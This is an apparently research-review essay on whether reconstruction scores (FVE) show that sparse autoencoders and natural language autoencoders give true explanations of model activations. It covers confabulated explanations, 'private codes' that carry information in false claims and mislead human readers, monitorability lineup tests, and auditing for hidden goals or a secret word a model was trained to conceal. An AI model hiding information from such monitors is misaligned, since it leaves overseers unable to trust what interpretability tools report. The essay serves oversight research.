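A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more consistent features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. When they raised the number of active entries from 32 to 80, the FVE rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. A different design had the same FVE of 0.90, with 60% of its features stable. Longer training makes features more consistent, but the FVE stops improving long before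 the consistency does. In a small model trained on arithmetic, Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that the reconstruction error leveled off by the 20th pass through the data, while the similarity between runs kept rising for more than a thousand passes.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer the best defense of the unstable features, which is that different runs may represent the same region of activation space with different directions, as the pure and mixed dictionaries do. In a synthetic example, they placed 80 features in arbitrary directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. Unstable features in GPT-2 behave similarly. They also contribute less to the reconstruction than stable ones and tend to respond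 to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words.

This is a good reply to the charge that unstable features are noise, but it doesn't justify their labels. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers label and edit individual entries, so it isn't enough for a group of entries to span the right region. They also argue that frozen SAEs do nearly as well as trained ones even when a classifier can use five entries at once. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE's classifiers were wrong 10% of the time and the best frozen SAE's 17%.

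Stability across runs is also a useful check where descriptions fail. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the descriptions could still score well, but most of the stable features disappeared. Stability doesn't prove that a feature is the model's own, though, since every run could produce the same mixed dictionary.

### The marker and the gene

Geneticists have a similar problem with polygenic scores, since many of the variants in them predict a trait only because they sit near a variant that affects it. Suppose 95% of the people with a harmless marker also carry a variant that raises blood pressure, and few people without the marker do. The marker will explain much of the variance that the causal variant explains, even though it has no effect on blood pressure. Editing the marker out of a person's DNA would not lower their blood pressure.

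The mistake shows when the association no longer holds, as often happens in a population with different ancestry. Similarly, the mixed dictionary's "legal" entry works as long as legal texts are formal, but the problem would show in a corpus of casual conversations about the law.

An SAE's features can be useful even if the model doesn't use them, just as a doctor can use a marker to decide whom to screen even if the marker doesn't cause the disease. Paulo and Belrose sensibly recommend treating the features as a practical way of dividing up activation space instead of a list of what the model "truly" uses. A feature's label is then a claim about when the feature is active, and someone who wants to know what the model does with it needs other evidence.

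Experiments can supply some of that evidence. In the Dallas experiment, replacing the Texas feature changed the model's answer, so the feature wasn't merely correlated with the answer. But such an experiment is less decisive than editing a gene, because two directions in activation space can overlap, whereas a marker and a causal variant are separate pieces of DNA, so we can change one without changing the other. If an SAE's entry has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the direction the model uses, adding 10 units of the entry also adds 6 units of the model's direction. The edit may then succeed even though the entry is mostly something else, which could be why soft-frozen SAEs are so good at editing.

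*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a related problem with counting the features that affect a model's output. By its measure, a trained SAE had 328 such features, and a dictionary of random directions had 225. Features from an SAE with a high FVE may also fail a fair experimental test. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), one SAE had an FVE of 0.97, but when researchers used 15 SAE dictionaries to steer the model, 13 did worse than a direction found with a single subtraction. Reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would do well.

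### What a random baseline adds

Random baselines are useful because the FVE of an untrained dictionary varies so much. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies two models that turn satellite data into lists of numbers. With 16 active entries from a dictionary of 1,024 random directions, the FVE was 0.78 for one model and about 0.54 for the other. A trained SAE with an FVE of 0.8 would have learned very little of use in the first case but a great deal in the second. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs with random dictionaries reached an FVE of 0.82 to 0.89 on image-processing models, but they used hundreds of active entries, more than the trained SAEs did. A fair baseline should therefore have the same number of active entries as the trained SAE.

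One way to report the comparison is to ask how much of the variance that the random dictionary leaves unexplained the trained one accounts for:

gain from learning = (FVE_trained − FVE_random) / (1 − FVE_random)

For the BatchTopK SAE in the table above, this is (0.85 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about 65%, with the frozen decoder as the baseline, but only about 30% with the soft-frozen decoder. Researchers who report such a figure have to state the baseline, as they do for the FVE itself. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as the SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and comparing the results on each metric separately.

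Comparing a score with a random dictionary's shows how much of it depends on learned directions, and comparing it with a random model's shows how much depends on anything the model has learned. Neither comparison can establish that the learned directions are the ones the model uses. For example, the mixed dictionary of (2, 1) and (1, 2) would easily outscore a typical random dictionary on the legal and formal texts, although the model uses neither of its directions.

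## Whether explanations that reconstruct well are true

The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't be true or false, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences, which people will naturally read as claims. Its training only requires that the reconstructor can identify from those sentences which activation to rebuild. The sentences could therefore allow good reconstruction without correctly describing what the activation represents.

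### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can get a high fraction of variance explained (FVE) by identifying an activation without describing what it does. Their hypothetical example is an explanation with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second would leave the FVE unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the FVE only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

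Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptive words can affect the reconstruction. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting difference in the reconstruction was enough to change the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the words pick out a state with some influence on the answer. That state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer. This seems right, but the experiment at least tested the words against the model's behavior, which computing the fraction of variance explained doesn't do.

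NLAs often use false claims to identify an activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, but a reconstructor could still use the explanation because it makes clear that the text is revealing someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the correct one.

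### Why no score can guarantee truth

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that a perfect FVE would be compatible with explanations that mislead everyone who reads them. Suppose an NLA's explanations are accurate, and we swap the words "dog" and "cat" in all of them. If the reconstructor swaps them back before processing the text, it rebuilds exactly the same activations as before. Writing V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor, s for the swap and s⁻¹ for its reversal:

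R(s⁻¹(s(V(x)))) = R(V(x))

If "dog" and "cat" are swapped in every explanation and the reconstructor swaps them back, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) stays the same, but every explanation that mentions a dog or a cat is now wrong. The argument works for any rewriting that the reconstructor can reverse, so no FVE threshold can rule out false explanations.

This doesn't show that training produces such NLAs. A wholesale swap of meanings is unlikely when training has a warm start in ordinary English. The paper allows that, among the NLAs researchers train, those that reconstruct better may also give truer explanations, but experiments would have to test this.

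### An NLA that started from false summaries

In July 2026, a research team tested how much an NLA's explanations depend on the summaries in its warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. For the control, Claude summarized the texts in the usual way. For the other NLA, Claude had to find the two or three features of each text most useful for predicting the next words, then write related statements that were all false. For example, when given a notice for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the text traced them to 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

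The results were as follows:

| | Control | Started from false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The team called a claim plausible if it was true of the text. They avoided the word "true" because nobody knows what the model was computing, so even a claim that doesn't fit the text might conceivably be right about the activation. To measure plausibility, they took 1,000 texts that were not in the training data and had Claude Opus 4.8 divide each explanation into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. Claude gave nonsense a 0 and skipped claims it couldn't check.

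By this measure, 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible, yet its FVE was only 0.02 below the control's. A developer who chose between the two by FVE would have almost no reason to prefer the one with ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also raised the control's own FVE from 0.61 to 0.70 while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds. This decline is more worrying than the second NLA's result, because developers do train NLAs the way the control was trained.

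The most likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each explanation. The warm-start instructions require the last passage of a summary to describe the very end of the text. Claude nearly always quoted the final words correctly, even when it had to make everything else up, and in the arpillera example it correctly gave the last word as "wheat". In separate tests on an NLA for Gemma-3-12B, removing the last passage of an explanation greatly increased the reconstruction error, while removing the two passages before it made little difference. An NLA that the July team trained on last passages alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

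Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without any explanation, and it reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. Much of an NLA's score may therefore come from information that an auditor could get by glancing at the transcript.

The false claims may also have helped reconstruction, because Claude's inventions were usually related to the text. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese villages for texts about folk art, a reconstructor could learn that a mention of Portuguese villages indicates a text about folk art.

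Training did remove some of the summaries' flaws. In another run, the team added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the NLA stopped writing it within 100 of roughly 780 training steps. When Claude instead wove a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a false claim that varies with the text can help, so training doesn't push the NLA to drop it.

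The experiment used one small, rather old model and little training data, and the paper says that larger models may behave differently. In practice, nobody would deliberately start an NLA from false summaries, so the result is best understood as showing how much falsehood the FVE can fail to detect. Other measurements are needed to find out how much falsehood there is in the explanations from NLAs that people use.

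### How often explanations are wrong

The most favorable figures come from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from the NLA's explanations and compare them with the text. The text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, work or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. This NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, though both of those produced far fewer plausible claims. The comparison is loose because the models and judges differ, but it provides no evidence that a higher FVE means more accurate explanations.

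Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model labeled each claim in their explanations as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text before the activation. The share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported was 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, because the text may neither confirm them nor rule them out. But only about 7% of the claims for Qwen were supported, close to the 7.6% that the July team found for the same model with a different judge.

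The same explanations are very useful for identifying the text. When another language model saw only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the original text, it picked the real continuation 97% to 99% of the time.

Errors also tend to be close to the truth. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and treating details with suspicion. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighboring tokens. These rules of thumb are useful, but more than a third of the themes were also wrong for Opus 4.6.

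### Whether reconstruction depends on individual claims

If the reconstructor relied mainly on true claims, the FVE would at least encourage accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time from an explanation and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

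Šekrst and Geld think this result reflects closeness to the text and has little to do with truth. If reconstruction depended on truth, a false claim would not help, however close it came. If it depends on how near a claim brings the reconstruction to the right activation, true claims should help most, near misses somewhat and unrelated claims least, which is the order Anthropic found. They also point out that a training signal that favored true claims should reduce confabulation over time. In Anthropic's measurements, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

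Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a stricter test, which replaces a claim with a false alternative instead of deleting it. A claim counts as grounded if this makes the reconstruction noticeably worse:

score with the original claim − score with the altered claim > threshold

The score is a cosine similarity, rescaled so that a mismatched explanation would get 0 and a perfect reconstruction would get 1. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on ordinary web text. But only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded, and this figure stayed between 1.6% and 4.2% at different thresholds.

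Dingeto stresses that 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses real grounding. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, reconstruction detected the topic only 28% of the time. If altering claims is about as sensitive, the real share would be 7% or 8%, which is still low. An explanation may also convey the same information in several places, so altering one changes little.

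Claims that hardly affect reconstruction one at a time can affect it a great deal together. Another researcher, working informally, replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation at once with others of the same type, so that "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" became "Austin". On Anthropic's released NLAs, this lowered the FVE by 0.39 on average, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.10. In an NLA the researcher had trained for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text, yet replacing them hurt reconstruction three times as much as replacing the general content. Some false details evidently carry information about the activation that the reconstructor uses, but in a form that misleads people.

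### Telling a true account from a close false one

Explanations with many false claims could still be useful if people could work out from them what is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this. For each of nearly 100 real conversations, a language model wrote a short account of one aspect of the conversation and up to eight alternatives that changed one or two facts. For example, an adventure about "reality-shifting" might become one about "time-traveling". A monitor, which could be another language model, then used an NLA explanation to try to pick out the true account.

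A lineup may give away the answer by itself, for instance if all the rivals share an awkward phrase. The paper therefore repeats each test with the explanation of a different conversation and uses the result as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of false accounts that the monitor ranks below the true one. If the floor is 0.6, a score of 0.7 is 25% of the way from the floor to a perfect score of 1.

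When the alternatives described other conversations, monitors that used the Qwen2.5-7B NLA had gains of 58% to 74%. When the alternatives were close rivals, a language model that read the explanation gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same language model gained 92% to 100% when it read the transcript, so the lineups were not too hard. The explanations could identify a conversation among unrelated ones, but they did not describe it well enough to reliably distinguish it from close rivals. This follows from the training, which does not require the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false account.

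The test is somewhat harsh on NLAs. Each explanation came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, which need not contain every detail of what came before, whereas auditors usually read explanations of many tokens. The test also concerns facts that auditors could look up in the transcript. The paper therefore adds a test of something they couldn't look up, namely whether the model would have answered a multiple-choice question differently without the hint in its prompt. A simple classifier could find this information in the activations of both models, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that activations may contain little information of this kind, but here they contained at least some that the verbalizer left out.

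### Private codes

False details that help the reconstructor could be part of a private code, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor use words in a way nobody else would understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more. The researchers don't regard the larger drop as a sign of a code, because these changes remove information.

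The paraphrase test is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, such as a choice between synonyms, but much weaker evidence against codes made of false claims. For example, if "snow" means that the story contains a parrot, a French translation will still mention snow, and a reconstructor that can process French can still infer the parrot.

Dingeto found codes of this second kind in small artificial cases. Dingeto made the texts, which were stories and marketplace scenes, by filling slots in a template, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a slot that the model had not yet reached in the text, so the claim could not have described anything in the activation.

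To check whether these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. The share of grounded claims in the coded slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

The evidence for private codes in full-sized NLAs is mixed. In the lineup experiments, Gemma's reconstructor made as much use of Qwen's explanations as Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests that Qwen's verbalizer has no important private code. But Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's with Gemma's explanations, so Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some conventions. Neither NLA was much help in telling true accounts from close rivals, even with its own reconstructor, so private codes are probably not the main reason that explanations are unreliable.

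### Whether training can make explanations more accurate

The obvious fix is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had finished their normal 500 steps of training and trained them for 50 more with an additional reward. They gave a language model the original text and several continuations that Qwen3-8B might have written, and it scored the accuracy of each explanation from 1 to 9. Specific correct claims earned the most credit, and claims that the scorer couldn't check earned none. This substantially improved accuracy, and the only clear downside was that the NLAs became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

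When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. In one text, an event's winner would receive Cornell gift cards and students of Korean would be honored. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is more accurate but less informative than a correct name would be.

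A vague explanation may sometimes be faithful to the activation. Dingeto found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from Qwen2.5-7B's activations only about a third as accurately as the general topic. If a name isn't in the activation, a verbalizer can only guess it or leave it out. But some names seem to be recoverable. The researcher who replaced names and numbers also tried rewarding the NLA for using ones that appear in the text. Over 800 training steps, the share that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. At least in that model, true details could replace false ones without making the reconstruction worse. However, the check only detects exact matches, so an NLA could satisfy it by using a correct name in a false sentence.

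Rewarding grounding was less successful. Dingeto tried two ways of training a verbalizer to make claims that the reconstruction depends on. Both raised the score used in training, but individual claims did no better on an independent test. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed what counted as a claim in the training score.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. They noticed that standard training doesn't reward some true but partial information. Suppose activations point north, south, east or west equally often. An explanation that narrows this down to "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer on average than it would be with no explanation. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives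 a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either north or east, the reconstructor can now use "east or west" to identify the activation as east.

With this change, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B, another open model. The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. However, most claims still lack support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require claims to be true either.

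Dingeto's solution is to train the model whose activations researchers want to read. Small components added during training train it to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can recover. In the artificial texts, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, the codes disappeared, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001. The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where 44% to 46% of the words that the NLA attributed to the text were in it, compared with 6% without the method. Developers also have to choose the facts in advance, so the method helps little with a hidden goal that nobody has thought of.

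False claims about the text therefore seem at least partly repairable without much loss of FVE, but they are also the claims that an auditor can most easily check against the transcript. None of these rewards directly tests claims about what the model is thinking or trying to do, because there is usually nothing to check them against. Bazzani and Mossing's judge neither rewards nor penalizes such claims. Training a verbalizer to make fewer false claims about the text may also reduce its false claims about the model's reasoning, but nobody has shown this. If all of an NLA's checkable claims are correct, users might trust its other claims too much.

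Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate claims that identify an activation from claims about its role, and include the error rate among checkable claims. They would treat this rate as a lower bound on the error rate among uncheckable claims. It is a sensible starting estimate, but it may not be a lower bound, because a claim that is harder to check isn't necessarily more likely to be false.

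They also suggest a test for claims about an activation's role. An auditor would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the FVE provides no support for the claim, and the report should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rabbit couplet, and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. But those edits often failed, so a failed edit would not prove a claim false.

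## Whether a rising score shows progress in interpretability

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) might be useful for tracking progress even if it is a flawed measure of understanding, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows whether a room is getting warmer. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that a tool's descriptions are true, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 could still mean that we understand more. Whether it does depends on which scores we compare. We can compare one tool's scores during its training, different tools' scores on the same model, or the scores of tools built for last year's models with those of tools built for this year's.

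### One tool during its training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide the best evidence that a rising FVE is a good sign. They tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several points in training. In each of five tests, they knew something that the activation probably contained and checked whether the explanations revealed it. One test used a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square was either always beside the correct answer or always beside a wrong one, and they checked whether the explanations showed which.

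Scores on the five tests rose along with the FVE in all three models, though some of the gains were small. On the Classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, while its FVE rose by at least 0.2 if it started from a typical value of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the rest of the information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words.

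These results show that a trained NLA is more informative than one that has had only the warm start. They are weaker evidence that the FVE measures how informative an NLA is, because any quantity that grows during training would have risen along with the test scores. For example, the FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so plotting the test scores against that logarithm would give much the same curves.

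As FVE rose, the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got steadily worse. A higher FVE may not require worse writing, though. The training reward was based on the logarithm of the reconstruction error, and in informal experiments without the logarithm, the explanations were much better written at the same FVE. However, training was slower and some test scores were slightly lower.

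Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took copies of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training and taught each copy to answer questions about activations. All of them did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had never learned to describe activations. But more NLA training didn't steadily improve the answers, and the copy with only the warm start sometimes beat the later ones.

### When the score rises and a test result falls

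Bazzani and Mossing followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. They averaged their results over four NLA designs with three training runs each, so a single unlucky run can't explain the pattern. Every test result improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. After that, the FVE kept rising but the results diverged:

| What the explanations should reveal | Change after the first 100 steps |
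|---|---|
| A secret word that a model has learned to conceal | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept that researchers added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| The age of a blog's author | Little change |
| How the model solved a math problem | Declined |
| The period in which a text was written | Declined |

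In the math test, Qwen3-8B had to answer each problem immediately with just a number, so any working happened inside the model. The NLA described the activation just before the answer, and a language model judged whether any of five explanations mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. In the other test whose score declined, the NLA described activations from prose written between 1700 and 1920, and a judge used the explanations to assign each text to one of three periods.

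Both tests are relevant to auditing because they concern information that questioning a model may not reveal. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an author's age group or native language, or the period of a text, from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself.

Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for why further training may not help. One is that the activations don't contain the information. This could be true of a blog author's age, which is also much harder for Claude Opus 4.8 to infer from a text than the author's native language or when the text was written. They suggest the same for the influence of hints, although the classifiers in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* did detect some information about that influence in activations.

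Another explanation is that the activations contain the information but training doesn't reward the NLA for reporting it. Explanations in this study are limited to 150 tokens, so including one fact leaves less room for others. Suppose a mention of Vieta's formula would add 0.005 to the FVE, while a quotation of the same length from the problem would add 0.02. Training will favor the quotation because it raises the FVE by 0.015 more, but an auditor could already read the quoted text in the transcript, which doesn't mention the formula. Bazzani and Mossing think this may be why the results for math and historical period declined. The reward also depends on a single layer and token, so the NLA isn't rewarded for reporting useful information that doesn't help to rebuild that one activation.

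The remaining possibility is that training rewards the information but the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it. This fits the secret words and the added concepts, and in these cases a rising FVE may well be a sign of further gains.

The decline on the math test is open to some doubt. The judge looked for a plausible technique, and nobody knows which technique Qwen3-8B used, so the early explanations may have scored well partly because they contained plausible guesses. The decline for historical period is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew when each text was written.

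The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and amounts of training and tested different things. Bazzani and Mossing point out that the test with the black squares concerns a fact in the text, while their own test with hints concerns what the model would have done without the hint. We expect a reward for reconstruction to help more with facts in the text. A developer who picks the version with the highest FVE may therefore get an NLA that is best for some purposes but not for others.

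Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also make most of their progress early. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced SAEBench, a set of eight tests for SAEs, and applied it at several stages of training. Many scores were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens. The slow gains after that may still matter, since a small improvement in a score can make a large practical difference.

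Two of the tests in SAEBench can give lower scores as training continues. One measures whether switching off a few features removes a bias from a classifier, such as the assumption that all doctors are men. The other measures whether switching off the features for one category, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that category and spares the others. Chanin found that the falling scores are probably due to flaws in the tests. On artificial data with known features, the bias test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. So when the FVE rises and a test score falls, we have to check that the test is sound before concluding that the SAE has become worse.

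### Two tools for the same model

Even if researchers measure two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same formula and text, the comparison can be unfair. One SAE may have more active entries, and more active entries nearly always improve reconstruction. Dictionary size matters too. *SAEBench* points out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time. It would have a separate entry for every activation, so its FVE would be 1, but we would have learned nothing about what different activations have in common.

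Developers of SAEs therefore usually compare reconstruction at a given sparsity, meaning a given number of active entries. To test whether this comparison is a good guide, Karvonen, Rager and their colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and measured reconstruction mostly by loss recovered. They concluded that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably lead to better results on other tests, and called it "necessary but not sufficient".

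Their main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole dictionary. This makes its reconstructions slightly worse than those of the best designs, but at typical sparsity levels it had the best results on five of the eight tests.

One of those tests measures feature absorption, which shows how better reconstruction at a given sparsity can make a dictionary harder to understand. Suppose an SAE has one entry for mammals and another for pigs, and uses both for every text about pigs. It could instead add the mammal direction to its pig entry and leave the mammal entry off for those texts. The rebuilt activation is the same, so the SAE achieves the same FVE with fewer active entries. But the entry labeled "mammals" now means "mammals except pigs", and someone who uses it to find texts about mammals will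 miss the ones about pigs.

Larger dictionaries had mixed effects. Increasing the number of entries from about 4,000 to 65,000 recovered more of the model's loss and made individual entries easier for language models to describe. But absorption worsened for every design, although only slightly for the Matryoshka SAEs. A team that reported only reconstruction would describe the larger dictionaries as progress and miss the worse absorption.

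Matryoshka SAEs did best on five tests, but these include the two that Chanin advises researchers not to use, which weakens the case for them. The other three measure absorption, how well single features identify concepts, and how cleanly researchers can edit facts, though Chanin didn't audit the absorption test. Results on these three tests still favor Matryoshka SAEs, even though their reconstruction is slightly worse.

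Chanin's audit also explains why researchers keep returning to reconstruction. It compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training runs for each. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each set of runs. Reconstruction error is thus much more precise than most of the alternatives, but it does not measure how much of a model we understand.

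The FVE may be a better guide when the SAEs being compared differ greatly. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 across four SAEs that Chanin deliberately made different, but only 0.08 across the similar Matryoshka variants. Even when the differences are large, a comparison should include partly random dictionaries like those of Korznikov and colleagues, which can come close to trained ones on several tests.

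NLAs can also gain FVE in ways that don't help a reader. When Bazzani and Mossing's NLA read activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its explanations shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. An auditor already has the original text. The 12-token NLA was better at identifying a text's historical period but showed no clear difference on the other tests.

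### SAEs against simpler methods

If better SAEs mean better understanding, they should eventually help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. It compared classifiers trained on the SAE features that differed most between the two answers with classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

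They expected the SAEs to help most when there were few examples, one answer was rare, many labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. A small set of meaningful features should make it harder for a classifier to learn accidental patterns. They measured the gain from adding SAE classifiers to a collection of standard methods and choosing the best on separate validation data, since picking the winner afterwards would have favored SAEs. With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and made the average result slightly worse. With few examples or rare answers, adding SAEs did not improve results on average. In direct comparisons with wrong labels or unfamiliar texts, the SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression and often did worse.

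In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels add that newer SAE designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity but didn't perform significantly better on these tasks. This result is the most relevant to FVE because it compares successive designs that researchers developed largely to improve reconstruction.

The comparison with the original activations is less damaging to SAEs than it may seem. A tool that returned every activation unchanged would have an FVE of 1 and would leave a classifier all the original information, but nobody would understand the activations any better. An SAE gives up some information for readable features, so it is at a disadvantage in a comparison that mainly measures accuracy. A commenter on the post argues that even an ideal SAE might do worse, because a model may have no feature for a task such as deciding whether one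 sentence implies another, while an ordinary classifier can combine hundreds of weak clues.

In another reply, a commenter accepts that the results matter little to people who use SAEs only to discover unknown features, but says they mean SAEs are much less useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than simple linear classifiers on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests that differed from the training examples. Partly as a result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025.

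The more favorable results mostly come from using SAEs for discovery. SAE features made it easy for Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that some sentences in a grammar dataset had the wrong labels, and that the AI-written texts in another dataset ended with a period more often than the human ones. They later found the same problems with simpler methods, but only after thinking of a suitable way to look. Peng and colleagues' defense of SAEs and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also concern discovery. These successes are good reasons to keep using SAEs, but they don't show that raising an SAE's FVE would make it better at discovery, because none of these studies varied the FVE while keeping the rest of the method the same.

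### Tools for different models

Claims about a whole field's progress usually compare different models, since companies replace their models every few months. The FVE can be misleading in such comparisons. Of the three NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. They warn against reading much into this, because they chose the amount of training for each model on practical grounds and the models differ.

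The reversal has several possible causes. Opus 4.6 is a more capable model, so its activations may contain more of the information being tested. Each verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, so the one for Opus 4.6 may also be better at turning an activation into useful sentences. The rest of a more capable model's activity could be harder to reconstruct. The FVE combines these effects into one number, and three models are too few to separate them.

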